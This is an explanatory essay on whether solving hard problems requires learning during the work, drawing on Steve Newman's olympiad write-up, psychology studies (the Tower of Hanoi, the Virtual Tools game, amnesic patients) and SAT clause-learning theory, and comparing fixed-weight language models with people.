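# Learning While Thinking: Trial-and-Error Problem Solving in People and Machines

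## What does it mean to learn and think at the same time?

A solver working by trial and error makes an attempt, fails, and uses the failure to choose the next attempt. This combines thinking, which means using what the solver already has to produce the next step, with learning, which means being changed by experience in a way that affects later attempts. People appear to do both at once. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly learn before anyone uses them, and some researchers believe this separation keeps the models from solving the hardest problems.

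### One olympiad problem

Steve Newman, who co-founded the startup that became Google Docs, competed for the United States at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in 1983 and 1984. His interest revived in July 2024, when Google DeepMind (2024) announced that its reinforcement-learning system AlphaProof, together with a geometry program, had solved four of that year's six problems. Newman worked on a few of the same problems, took notes on his own thinking, and wrote up problem 3 in Second Thoughts' *What It's Like To Solve a Math Olympiad Problem*.

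Contestants get four and a half hours each day to solve three problems, according to Bajnok, Berman and Treviño's *Report on the 65th Annual International Mathematical Olympiad*. The third problem each day is the hard one. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* notes that these problems sometimes trouble professional mathematicians because they require new ideas and many steps. Newman estimates that he took at least two or three times as long as the rules allow.

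The problem starts with any finite list of positive whole numbers, which Newman calls the preamble. The list then continues forever, with each new number being the count of how many times the last number has appeared so far. After 1 1 2 1 comes 3, because the last number is 1 and there are three 1s. The task is to prove that if you read only every other number, you eventually get a repeating loop.

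Newman began with the smallest preamble, a single 1, and got 1 1 2 1 3 1 4 1 5 1 6 1, in which every second number is a 1 after the first two. He guessed that 1 would always end up as the most frequent number, whatever the preamble, because a number has to appear once before it can appear three times, so 1s should be more common than anything else. He tried to prove this and failed. He habitually suspects statements that look true but are hard to prove, so he tried the preamble 1 2 2. It continues 2 3 1 2 4 1 3 2 5 1, and from then on 2s appear as often as 1s, which showed that his guess was wrong.

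Newman tried more examples, and they baffled him. One of them, starting from 3 3, takes nine steps to settle into a pattern, but he miscounted the 4s partway through and thought it took eighteen. The long, messy result later encouraged him to treat the settling as the thing to explain. With no plan, he decided to prove whatever he could. He found that if m is the largest number in the preamble, then no number bigger than m can appear more than m times. He also found that the numbers that keep appearing forever form an unbroken run from 1 up to some k, and that the sequence eventually alternates between these small numbers and much larger ones.

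That looked like progress, since the problem concerns every other number. Newman then spent some time looking for a measure of how unsettled the sequence was, one he could show must always fall, in the way that each swap in a sorting procedure reduces the number of out-of-order pairs. He drew a grid with one row for each small number, and he had what he calls a fuzzy sense that numbers that had fallen behind needed to catch up before the loop could begin. He didn't find a measure and gave up on the idea.

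Another standard trick worked. If each state of a process depends only on the previous state, and there are finitely many possible states, the process must eventually repeat. The sequence does not fit this description, because each number depends on the whole history, but the grid nearly does. After the irregular early terms, the next small number depends only on how the last one ranks by frequency. If the last one is the second most frequent, the next is 2. In the run from 1 2 2, 2 is the most frequent small number and 1 is the second, so a 1 follows each 2 and a 2 follows each 1. Newman proved that the counts of the small numbers always stay within a fixed distance of each other. There are therefore only finitely many patterns of gaps between the counts, and because each pattern determines the next, the small numbers must eventually repeat in a cycle.

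Much of this was thinking in the sense given above. Newman already knew that one works small examples first, how a proof by contradiction goes, what "eventually periodic" means, and that a process with finitely many states repeats. None of that knowledge changed as he worked. Other steps changed how he approached the problem. The run from 1 2 2 removed a belief that would have influenced every later attempt. He learned from the alternation result to stop looking at the large numbers, which he came to regard as mere tokens for keeping count. The fuzzy sense of numbers catching up is the most interesting of these changes, because it led him into the dead end and yet closely resembles the idea that finished the proof, where the small numbers advance "in lockstep". Newman does not connect the two himself.

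These changes also differ in how well they can be recorded on paper. Another mathematician could use the propositions on Newman's yellow pad at once, but nobody could have learned the hunch from reading it.

### Training and use in a brain and in a language model

Two months later, the journalist Timothy B. Lee retold Newman's story in *LLMs are much worse than humans at learning from experience* (Lee, 2024) and used it to compare people with machines. He borrowed two terms from AI engineering, "training" for the period in which a model acquires its abilities and "inference" for the period in which people use it. Lee argued that Newman's brain was doing both at once. The inference part consisted of familiar strategies, which Lee thought a language model could learn from enough examples of correct proofs. Such a problem is hard because there are endless examples to work, guesses to test and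 ways to write a proof. Newman solved it because his feel for the problem improved as he worked, which made him choosier about what to try. In a follow-up that Lee quotes, Newman wrote that discoveries made along the way keep "forcing us to constantly replan".

This is one man's report on his own mind, and he set out to compare himself with a machine. Newman's original post ends by stressing the large number of strategies and concepts he needed and already had, and the emphasis on learning came later.

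A language model keeps the two apart by construction. It is a neural network, a large mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. When developers release the model they normally stop making these adjustments. From then on it is a fixed-weight model, and use does not alter it. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job has no effect on its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. (Transformer here is a news publication; the same word also names the network design behind most language models.)

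What does change in use is the context, meaning the text that the model can read at a given moment. It includes the user's question, any documents supplied with it, and the model's own earlier reasoning and notes. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes

P(next token | context, weights),

picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats. The weights in that expression are the same at the first token and at the millionth. If the model is doing better after an hour of work than at the start, the cause has to lie in the context, or in quantities that the network computes from it. Features that let a chatbot "remember" a user work the same way: software stores text in a separate database and puts it back into the context when it seems relevant.

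In-context learning is improvement caused by what is in the context, with the weights fixed. A model given Newman's counting rule and three sample sequences may continue a fourth correctly, even if no such rule occurred in its training. The improvement disappears when the text is deleted. Transformer dates the first demonstration of in-context learning to OpenAI's GPT-3, in 2020. A solver that handles its fifth attempt better because of its first four has learned something under the definition given at the start, wherever the change is stored, though some sources, including Transformer, prefer to reserve the word "learning" for changes to the weights. Whether in-context learning is enough is a separate and contested question.

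Reinforcement learning is a way of setting a model's weights. The model makes attempts, a procedure scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored higher more likely. The model can therefore discover methods that nobody demonstrated. In imitation learning, the model instead learns to predict what a demonstrator would do next. Developers usually use both methods before releasing a model.

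Test-time training means changing a model's weights while it works on a task, using data from that task. For Newman's problem, a program might generate thousands of easier variants, say with preambles of only two numbers, let the model attempt them, adjust the weights according to the results, and then return to the original. The program could make these adjustments with reinforcement learning, since "test-time training" refers to when the weights change, not the method used to change them.

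Newman's yellow pad corresponds only loosely to a model's context, and his brain to its weights. A person can hold a thought in mind for several minutes without retaining it, and Newman's account doesn't distinguish what he was only holding in mind from what had changed in him permanently.

### What people believed about the models of 2024

In December 2024, Lee wrote that language models "seem incapable of learning new concepts at inference time". He included o1, an OpenAI model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. He thought a model was unlikely to learn a concept from examples in its context if the concept was missing from its training data, and he predicted that human-like reasoning would take at least one more breakthrough on the scale of the transformer. His view was reasonable given the models available at the time.

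In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It worked through hours-long proofs without external aids, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*. By April 2026 algorithms were in some cases proposing a conjecture, proving it and verifying the proof with little human help, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The mathematician Terence Tao told the magazine that the work involved "a lot of throwing things at the wall to see what sticks."

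Neither result shows that a model acquired a new concept while it worked. A medal could just as well reflect better strategies learned beforehand. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence by examining the internal representations of an open model, QwQ-32B, as it solved planning puzzles. The model's representations of the puzzle became more refined as it reasoned, and inserting the refined versions at an early stage raised its accuracy. The representations therefore changed in a useful way while the weights stayed fixed. Whether this counts as learning a new concept depends on how strictly "concept" is defined.

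Lee's own wording has also shifted. In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”* (2026), Lee wrote that a model's capacity to learn new patterns is "greatly reduced" once training ends. That is a weaker claim than "incapable", and experiments can address how much of the capacity remains.

### Three claims that travel together

The argument from Newman's afternoons to the limits of machines contains three separate claims:

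1. People learn while they are solving a problem, and not only between problems.
2. Hard problems require this. A solver that took nothing from its failures would not finish in any reasonable time.
3. The learning has to be a lasting change in the solver itself, and notes cannot replace it.

Each of the three claims could be true without the others. Writers often go straight from the observation about people to the conclusion about machines, and Newman's story makes this seem natural because all three claims seem true of him. But people might learn constantly as they work only because brains can't avoid it, while a machine that makes a million attempts might succeed without learning. Or hard problems might require learning, but a well-kept notebook might supply all of it.

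Each claim needs different evidence. Psychologists can study whether people learn while solving problems by watching them work and testing what has changed. Whether hard problems require such learning is partly a mathematical question about how much using failed attempts reduces the number of attempts a search needs, and the answer may vary from problem to problem. Researchers can test the claim about notes by giving a fixed-weight model a good record of its own work and seeing where it stops improving. To conclude that fixed-weight models cannot solve hard problems, they would need to show both that those problems require learning and that notes are not an adequate substitute. Even convincing evidence that people learn while solving problems would not establish either point.

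Researchers disagree most about the claim about notes. Lee's 2026 case for it rests on implicit knowledge, the things one knows but cannot put into words. He pasted an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012 into ChatGPT, which named him as the author after nine paragraphs but could not identify any specific clue. So models have implicit knowledge, but according to Lee they get most or all of it in training. An AI agent that works for a long time periodically clears its context and continues from files it has written, losing whatever it could not write down. Lee compares this to an office that hires a different temp every week, each of whom starts by reading the previous temp's notes. He concedes that a model may get further than the comparison suggests, because it reads far faster than a temp and can go through hundreds of handovers in the time a person needs for one.

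Steven Byrnes goes further than Lee, arguing in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that real learning needs a rule for permanently changing the weights, and that no system of scratchpads can replace it. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, rejects the premise and expects that continued scaling of present systems will produce something indistinguishable from the way humans learn.

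Part of this disagreement may be about time. Newman needed what he learned to last for some hours, and much of it was on the pad. Lee's main example is what he learned in more than twenty years as a journalist, which he says he could never write down for a successor. Notes could be enough for the olympiad problem but not for the career, so anyone who says the change must be "lasting" should also say how long it must last.

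## Do people learn while they solve a problem?

Nobody measured anything while Steve Newman worked on his olympiad problem, but psychologists can record what solvers say while working, count their attempts, compare people with programs that lack some ability, and study patients who no longer form lasting memories. For a long time, few psychologists studied learning and problem solving together. Anderson (1993) describes "nearly a century of mutual neglect" between the two fields.

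### Ninety minutes with the Tower of Hanoi

Yuichiro Anzai and Herbert Simon studied learning during problem solving in *The Theory of Learning by Doing* (1979). They asked one woman to solve the Tower of Hanoi several times while saying her thoughts aloud. The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and in this version five disks of different sizes, stacked on A with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to C, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. VanLehn (1989), who later reexamined the transcript in *Rule Acquisition Events in the Discovery of Problem Solving Strategies*, reports that the woman worked for about 90 minutes without any instruction.

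On her first try she gave up after 11 moves and concluded, correctly, that her opening move had been wrong. On her second she started with the other move and solved the puzzle. She then went back to a puzzle with a single disk, worked up through two, three and four, and solved the five-disk version again. By then she seemed happy with her method, and she solved the puzzle a last time only because the experimenter asked her to.

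Anzai and Simon identified four strategies, which she used in this order:

1. Selective search. She considered only disks that were free to move. She avoided moving the same disk twice in a row, and avoided putting the smallest disk back where it had just come from.
2. Goal-peg. She named intermediate targets, such as getting disk 4 to peg B, and aimed to bring the largest disk to C first and then the smaller ones in turn.
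3. Disk subgoaling. She started from the largest disk that was not yet on C, asked which disk blocked it and where that one would have to go, and repeated the question until she reached a disk she could move. "Oh yes, 3 will have to go to C first," one of these chains begins.
4. Pyramid subgoaling. She reasoned backwards in the same way, but about whole stacks. To get three disks to C, she would first get the top two to B.

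The fourth strategy solves the puzzle for any number of disks. To move a stack of n, the solver moves the n − 1 upper disks out of the way, moves the bottom disk, and puts the n − 1 back on top. If M(n) is the number of moves this takes, then

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, or 31 moves for five disks. A person using selective search may well reach the end without noticing any of this.

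To explain how she got from one strategy to the next, Anzai and Simon wrote a program that keeps a record of its recent reasoning and looks for patterns in it. The program adds a rule against repeating a series of moves that led to a bad position, and a rule in favour of repeating one that led to a good position. If a series keeps recurring, the program stores it as a unit that it can use in one step. The program went through the same strategies as the woman, also without feedback, and Anzai and Simon took this as a sign that their mechanism was psychologically plausible.

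That argument has since weakened, because in 1989 VanLehn described three other programs that made some or all of the same transitions in very different ways. The order of the strategies is therefore better established than the mechanism behind it.

VanLehn analysed the transcript line by line to find out what an observer can see at the moment someone learns. His model accounted for 96% of the lines. On his analysis, the woman did all her learning in 11 short episodes in which she stopped solving the puzzle and worked on her method, sometimes by planning and running small experiments. Getting stuck triggered only some of these episodes. She adopted the new rules gradually, because the old ones kept competing with them and because she seems to have been deliberately cautious about generalising.

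This is unusually direct evidence that a person can learn in the middle of a problem, but much weaker evidence that she had to. Apart from the first move of the session, every move she made was the best one available, so what she learned later never shortened her route and shows up only in what she said. As far as her moves show, the only useful thing the failed first try taught her was that she had first moved the smallest disk to the wrong one of two possible pegs. After her second try she was improving a method that already worked, as the instructions had encouraged her to do. She is also a single subject, and VanLehn chose her transcript because it was known to contain a lot of learning.

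### A game in which people fail first

A better test needs a task that most people get wrong at first and then get right. *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019) introduced such a task, called the Virtual Tools game. Each level is a two-dimensional scene containing a red object and a green goal area. The player picks one of three oddly shaped tools and places it somewhere in the scene. Objects then fall and collide under gravity, and the red object either reaches the goal or doesn't. The player gets one placement per attempt, and can reset the scene and try again after a failure.

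The researchers recruited 94 people online and gave each person 14 of 20 levels. Players could skip a level after two minutes. On average, they solved 81% of the levels and took about 4.5 attempts per level. Success rates ranged from 31% on the hardest level to 100% on the easiest. On a level designed to defeat the obvious approach, one player laid down a tool as a bridge, apparently expecting the ball to start rolling by itself. When it didn't, the player realised that the ball needed a push, spent several attempts working out how to push it by hooking a tool around a ledge, and then needed several more to get the position right.

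Allen and colleagues explain this behaviour with a program called "Sample, Simulate, Update". It starts from a crude idea of what might be worth trying: it picks one of the movable objects and considers placing a tool somewhere above or below it, with all three tools equally likely. It then imagines the result using a game physics engine. The engine adds random errors to collisions, because people also predict collisions imprecisely. The program simulates each candidate placement four times and scores it by how much difference the tool made:

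reward = 1 − (closest distance to the goal with the tool ÷ closest distance without it),

where the distance with the tool is an average over the four simulations. If the ball would have stopped 10 centimetres short without help and gets within 2 centimetres with the tool, the placement earns 0.8. When a score passes a set threshold, the program makes that placement in the actual game. If it has gone through more than five candidates and none is good enough, it plays the best one so far.

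For each tool, the program keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over positions. It updates these distributions from both imagined and real outcomes, using a simple form of reinforcement learning that shifts them towards placements that scored well. Later candidates therefore tend to be close to earlier near misses. Occasionally the program draws a candidate from its original crude guess instead, which keeps it from refining a bad idea forever.

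The program behaved much like the players. It needed 4.24 attempts per level on average, against 4.48 for people, and the levels that were hard for people tended to be hard for the program too. Across levels, the correlation between the program and people was 0.71 for the number of attempts and 0.86 for the success rate. Allen and colleagues then removed the initial guess, the simulator and the updating, one at a time. Each of the resulting versions matched people's progress significantly less well than the full program and typically needed more attempts. The version without updating still chose sensible placements and checked them in simulation, but it did not use the results of earlier attempts to choose later ones.

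In a second experiment, 50 new people played 10 new levels, and the researchers did not adjust the program. The full version again matched people closely, with correlations of 0.85 for attempts and 0.95 for success. Removing the initial guess or the simulator again made the match worse. Removing the updating made no reliable difference (p = 0.055), though the trend was in the expected direction. Allen and colleagues suggest that their scoring or updating rule may have suited the new levels less well. That may be true, but the evidence for updating still comes mainly from the first 20 levels.

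Allen and colleagues also tried a version that used the outcomes to correct its estimates of how dense, slippery or bouncy the objects were, but did not learn where to place tools. It did about as well as the version that learned nothing, so there is no sign that players were learning how the game's world worked. They seem to have started with a good enough idea of that and to have learned, level by level, how to use it. The researchers would expect a different result if an object turned out to be unusually heavy or glued down.

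Practice beforehand did not make up for the lack of a simulator, at least with the methods of the time. A reinforcement-learning agent without one trained on 4,500 randomly generated levels and kept updating during the test, but it solved levels barely more often than random guessing did.

### New knowledge without new observations

The program learns partly from attempts it only imagined. Allen and colleagues call this an example of "learning by thinking", a term they take from the Princeton psychologist Tania Lombrozo. Her review, *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (2024), gathers evidence that people gain knowledge and abilities without observing anything new.

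The best-known case is explaining something to oneself. Researchers in the 1980s noticed that good students spent more time than poor ones explaining the text and examples to themselves. The good students might just have worked harder, so later experimenters prompted some students to explain and left others alone. The prompted students learned more, and their advantage was largest on problems that went beyond the material they had studied.

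Thinking can also expose a mistake. Many people have sound intuitions about force and motion but also hold the old idea of impetus, roughly that a moving object carries a push inside it that gradually runs out. In one experiment that Lombrozo describes, thought experiments brought out both sets of intuitions, and participants were afterwards less likely to endorse the impetus answers. In another, people judged arguments without knowing that some were ones they had made earlier in the session. They rejected their own invalid arguments about two-thirds of the time.

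Lombrozo argues that people can learn without new information because they may hold knowledge in a form that the relevant mental process cannot use. For example, XLVIII and 48 are the same number, but it is easier to see that 48 is even, and much easier to multiply it. Explaining, simulating, comparing and reasoning can each put existing knowledge into a form that allows new inferences. She adds that a mind with unlimited time and memory would not need this, because it would have worked out every consequence of each observation immediately.

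The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson had earlier proposed a related explanation of insight, the experience of being stuck and then suddenly seeing what to do. In his account, how a solver first represents a problem determines which of their knowledge comes to mind. With a poor representation, the solver may already know the decisive step and still not think of it. They get unstuck when the representation changes, for example because they drop a restriction that the problem never contained. The move from disks to pyramids on the Tower of Hanoi fits this account, since the woman began to treat several objects as one. Newman's decision to regard the large numbers in his sequence as mere tokens fits it too, and neither solver was given a new fact about the problem.

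Not all of this evidence shows learning by thinking alone. Studies of analogy usually give participants the analogy, so the benefit comes partly from the experimenter. The evidence is also hard to use to separate people from machines. Lombrozo's opening example is GPT-4, which first denied that 420 is 60% of 700, then did the multiplication and corrected itself, with no change to its weights. If a person who corrects their own error this way has learned something, it is hard to say why GPT-4 had not.

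### Solving problems without lasting memory

If learning during a problem depends on lasting memory, people who cannot form new lasting memories should be able to reason but should struggle with problems that take a long time. The most famous such patient is Henry Molaison, known in the research literature as H.M. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to control his epilepsy. The operation reduced his seizures but immediately caused a "dense global amnesia" (Corkin, 2013, *The Nature of Amnesia*). Corkin extended the studies of him that Brenda Milner had begun. He kept his short-term memory and most of his command of language.

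He could still solve problems that drew on old knowledge. Skotko et al. (2004) report that he worked on two or more crosswords a day, a habit since about age 15. But he had trouble learning new material. In *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) found that he retained something of a maze only if it was short enough to fit within his immediate memory span, and even then he learned slowly.

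Studies conflict on whether people with amnesia can learn to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In 1981, Neal Cohen and Suzanne Corkin reported that H.M. learned to solve it, although he did not remember seeing it before. That report and a 1985 paper became a standard example of a mental skill that patients with amnesia could learn. But in 2001, Xu and Corkin reported that H.M. and another severely amnesic patient were unable to learn it. Corkin, who co-wrote all three papers, came to regard the earlier interpretation as a misconception.

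Studies of other patients suggest the length of the puzzle matters. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* reviews research on people with a severe memory disorder that usually follows long-term heavy drinking. In one experiment, six amnesic patients, five of them with this syndrome, repeatedly solved the five-disk puzzle over two days and did not improve as healthy people did. In another, one patient with the syndrome learned the three-disk version, which takes seven moves, as quickly as ten healthy people.

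*The Assessment of Cognitive Procedural Learning in Amnesia* (Winter, Broman and colleagues, 2001) suggests an explanation for the conflict. Its patient, M.S., had damage to the hippocampus and improved normally within each day's session, but carried over less than normal from one day to the next. M.S. later solved the puzzle by finding the "odd–even rule", a shortcut that can be put into words. Winter and colleagues conclude that the puzzle is a bad test of unconscious skill, since a patient may solve it by finding a rule and then forget the rule. The same patient could therefore appear to learn on one day but not on another.

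The later, negative result on H.M. probably deserves more weight than the earlier one. One of the researchers who reported it had also reported the earlier finding and had every reason to defend it. The later result also agrees with the five-disk experiment. But all of these studies had very few patients, and their brain damage differed. Three disks are also easier than five for reasons unrelated to memory, such as needing less planning.

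With those cautions, the preserved reasoning on short problems suggests that people can solve a problem without forming new lasting memories if they can hold it in mind or draw on what they already know. They have trouble when a later step depends on something they discovered too long ago to remember. M.S.'s improvement within a session did not guarantee that any of it would remain the next day, but memories that last only a few hours might be enough to solve a problem that takes an afternoon.

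H.M.'s best-known success combined lasting memory with outside help. Over three days he became better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he did not remember practising, and he was later found to keep the skill for as long as a year. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that the experimenters explained the task to him in words at every session. Their instructions supplied what he could not remember, but they could not have given him the steadier hand he gained through practice.

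### Learning, or search held in mind

Someone might object that much of this isn't learning. A chess player who considers a move, sees that it loses a piece and considers another has searched through some possibilities but knows no more about chess than before. A person who remembers for a minute that the tool was too far left, and places it further right, may be doing the same. On this view, the solver hasn't changed and is only keeping track of a search in working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about.

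The objection is strongest against the Virtual Tools results. Players typically needed a handful of attempts, few enough to keep in mind. The program that imitates them also starts each level from the same crude guess, so it keeps nothing it learned on the previous level.

The explanation that people are only keeping a plan in mind is much less convincing for the Tower of Hanoi. The woman's strategies lasted from one solution to the next, across dozens of moves. She also kept using old rules for a while after finding new ones, which is typical of habits and hard to explain by a plan alone. The students who explained things to themselves did better on later problems, too.

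Whether people learn while playing the game depends on what learning means. In the broad sense used so far, a player who stops trying to build a bridge because the first one failed has learned something, even if the change is brief. Under a stricter definition, more human problem solving would count as happening without learning, which would weaken the argument about machines. If people solve these levels just by holding a few failures in mind, a fixed-weight model with those failures in its context might be able to do the same.

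The first of the three claims, that people learn while solving a problem, is well supported, and the Tower of Hanoi transcript alone nearly establishes it. The second, that hard problems require such learning, has only limited support. Updating helped on the first 20 game levels but not reliably on the next ten, and none of these puzzles is hard in the way an olympiad problem is. The third claim is that the learning must be a lasting change in the solver. The amnesia studies show that losing lasting memory impairs performance on longer tasks, but they were designed to distinguish kinds of memory. A direct test would give an amnesic patient a complete written record of their own earlier attempts and see how far they could get with it.

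## Does learning during a search make a provable difference?

For one kind of problem, called satisfiability or SAT, computer scientists have proved how much a solver can gain by learning from its failures. A SAT problem has variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses. A clause is a set of options joined by "or", such as (not-x or y), and it holds if at least one option is true. The solver has to find values that make every clause hold, or prove that none exist. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, so nobody can try them all once n reaches a hundred or so. Even so, engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check processor designs, and mathematicians have used them to settle open questions in group theory, according to *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal, 2011; first appeared in 2004).

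### Recording the reason for a failure

The basic solver dates from the early 1960s. It picks a variable and guesses its value. If all but one of the options in a clause are now false, the remaining option must be true, so the solver sets that option's variable accordingly. It repeats this step, called propagation, until nothing more follows. If every option in some clause becomes false, the guess has failed, and the solver backtracks by returning to the latest guess whose other value it hasn't tried and switching it.

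Take these five clauses:

- (not-x or y)
- (not-x or z)
- (not-y or not-z)
- (not-a or x)
- (not-b or x)

Suppose the solver guesses that a is true. The clause (not-a or x) forces x to be true, which forces y and z to be true. But (not-y or not-z) rules out y and z both being true, so the solver backtracks and makes a false. If it next guesses that b is true, it derives x, y and z again and fails in the same way.

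After the first failure, a solver with conflict-driven clause learning starts from the violated clause and traces back what forced each value. Both y and z were true because x was, so x being true was enough to cause the failure, whatever the value of a. The solver adds the clause (not-x) to its list. Propagation immediately makes a and b false, and the solver never tries either of them again. It only has to choose values for y and z that aren't both true.

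The solver could also have traced the failure back to a and recorded (not-a). That clause is just as correct, but it wouldn't have prevented the failure with b, so the gain depends on which cause the solver records. Many solvers look for causes that lie on every chain of deductions from the latest guess to the contradiction, and choose the one closest to the contradiction, which is x in this example.

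Learning avoids only one failure here, but it can avoid far more. Suppose we add the clauses (x or w) and (x or not-w), which together require x to be true, so that the formula has no solution. Suppose also that this formula is part of a larger one, and a plain solver has already guessed values for 20 unrelated variables. Each time it reaches the contradiction, it goes back only one guess, so it has to rediscover the contradiction for all 2²⁰ (just over a million) combinations of those values. The learning solver records (not-x) after its first failure. Without any guesses, propagation from that clause then requires w to be both true and false, which proves that no solution exists.

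### Comparing solvers that always guess well

The plain solver would have finished almost at once if it had guessed x first, so its slowness might have been bad luck. To rule out luck, theorists compare how well solvers could do if they always made the best possible guess. When a formula has no solution, the record of a complete failed search is a proof that it has none. Theorists can work out how short that record could be with the best guesses, and no actual run can be shorter.

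These proofs all use one rule, resolution, which derives (A or B) from (A or x) and (B or not-x), where A and B are any sets of options. In the example, (not-y or not-z) and (not-x or y) give (not-x or not-z). Combining this with (not-x or z) gives (not-x), the clause that the solver learned. A proof that no solution exists ends with an empty clause, which has no options and so cannot be true.

Plain backtracking corresponds to tree-like resolution, in which each derived clause can be used only once. A tree-like proof that uses (not-x) in two places has to derive it twice. General resolution can reuse a derived clause any number of times, like a lemma in mathematics.

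The difference can be enormous. Ben-Sasson, Impagliazzo and Wigderson (2004), in *Near Optimal Separation of Tree-like and General Resolution*, constructed formulas of size n that have general resolution proofs of length O(n), meaning at most proportional to n, while every tree-like proof has length at least

exp(Ω(n / log n)),

where Ω means "at least a constant times". To get a sense of the scale, n / log₂ n is about 100 when n is 1,000, and 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. The constant in the exponent could make the actual number much smaller or larger, but the gap keeps growing with n.

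Pebbling formulas help explain this. They describe tasks that depend on one another, each of which may be done in several ways. Some tasks need no preparation, and any other task gets done once its predecessors are done, yet the formula also includes the condition that the final task never gets done. The contradiction is easy to prove by working from the tasks that need no preparation to the final one. But several later tasks can depend on the same earlier one, and a tree-like proof has to prove again each time that the earlier one gets done.

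Beame and colleagues were the first to prove that clause learning is exponentially stronger than tree-like resolution. Their proof used a rule they had devised for choosing the learned clause. They also considered restarts, in which a solver drops all its current guesses but keeps the clauses it has learned. They showed that with unlimited restarts, a slightly altered learning solver can match general resolution up to a polynomial factor, meaning a fixed power of the problem's size. The altered solver could guess a value for a variable that propagation had already set, deliberately causing a contradiction to learn from.

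Real solvers don't do this, and Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche proved in *On the Power of Clause-Learning SAT Solvers with Restarts* (2009) that they don't need to. Their result covers solvers that record "asserting" clauses, as modern solvers generally do. These clauses force a new value as soon as the solver backtracks. Pipatsrisawat and Darwiche gave the full treatment in *On the power of clause-learning SAT solvers as resolution engines* (2011).

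So on some problems, a solver that learns nothing from its failures would take impractically long even with perfect guesses, while one that learns can finish in far fewer steps if it makes the right choices. This proves the claim that hard problems require learning, but only for one type of solver and certain families of formulas.

However, the theorems don't guarantee that a solver will find a short proof, even when one exists. The equivalence with general resolution also assumes very frequent restarts. *On CDCL-based proof systems with the ordered decision strategy* (2019) reports that in most of the models theorists have studied, a solver working on a formula with n variables restarts roughly n² times for every clause in the proof it is imitating. The comparison also covers only formulas without a solution, because if a solution exists, a solver with perfect guesses would guess it directly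 and learning would add nothing.

Beame and colleagues ran zChaff, one of the best learning solvers of the time, on pebbling formulas. In principle it could solve them in time proportional to their size, but it did badly with its normal order of guesses. They then wrote a program to work out a good order from the diagram of tasks behind the formula, and zChaff became exponentially faster when it used that order. A bad order can make a learning solver as slow as a plain one, because it spends its time recording clauses that it never uses again.

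Learning also helped more with some kinds of formulas than others. In the early 2000s, the best solvers for randomly generated formulas did no learning, while formulas from real applications seemed to require it. Beame and colleagues attribute the difference to structure, such as causes and effects in a planning problem. That makes sense, since recording the reason for a failure helps only if the same reason would otherwise cause more failures.

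### When every lesson is in the wrong terms

Clause learning fails on some problems that look easy. One is based on the pigeonhole principle, the obvious fact that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only n holes. To turn it into a SAT problem, let p(i, j) mean that pigeon i sits in hole j. One clause for each pigeon requires it to sit in some hole, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons prevents the pair from sharing that hole. With 21 pigeons and 20 holes, this gives 420 variables and 4,221 clauses.

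Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that no polynomial in the size of these formulas bounds the length of their shortest resolution proofs. The length grows exponentially, as Nordström and de Rezende (2023) explain in their lecture notes *Computability and Complexity*. They describe the theorem as showing that resolution cannot count. Resolution can derive everything a clause-learning solver derives, so Haken's result also applies to the solver, no matter how well it guesses, how often it restarts or which clauses it records.

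The difficulty disappears if the proof may define new variables. In extended resolution, an idea of Grigori Tseitin's, one can introduce a variable at any point as a name for some combination of the existing ones. Stephen Cook used this in *A short proof of the pigeon hole principle using extended resolution* (1976). His idea is to turn the problem into a smaller copy of itself. Suppose n + 1 pigeons did fit into n holes. Take away the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was sitting in that hole, move it to the place that the removed pigeon has left free. Now n pigeons fit into n − 1 holes. The new variables describe this arrangement:

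q(i, j) = p(i, j) or (p(i, n) and p(n + 1, j)).

In words, pigeon i is now in hole j if it was there already, or if it was in the last hole and the removed pigeon was in hole j. The proof derives the pigeonhole clauses for the q variables, defines a new set of variables from the q variables, and repeats this until two pigeons have to share one hole. The whole proof has length O(n⁴). *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (Grosof, Zhang and Heule, 2022) later gave one of length O(n³).

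This is a precise model of needing a new concept. The variable q(i, j) adds no information about the pigeons, and anyone could replace it with its definition wherever it occurs. Yet without such variables the proof is exponentially long, however much the solver learns in the old terms. No individual failure leads to Cook's definition, because a learned clause only summarises why one set of guesses went wrong. The definition depends on noticing that the problem contains a smaller version of itself. People sometimes get unstuck in a similar way, by representing a problem differently. Both Cook and Grosof's team constructed their proofs by hand. A useful definition is easy to check, but finding one automatically means searching a vast number of possibilities.

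The pigeonhole principle also has short proofs that don't introduce new variables. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) gives short proofs in systems whose steps can be any logical formula, not just a clause. The lecture notes *Boolean Satisfiability* (Hirsch, 2026) give another using cutting planes, a method that works with inequalities. The n + 1 pigeons each need at least one place, which adds up to at least n + 1, but the n holes each offer at most one, which adds up to at most n. A solver that can already add doesn't have to invent anything for this problem, so whether a problem requires a new concept depends on which concepts the solver starts with.

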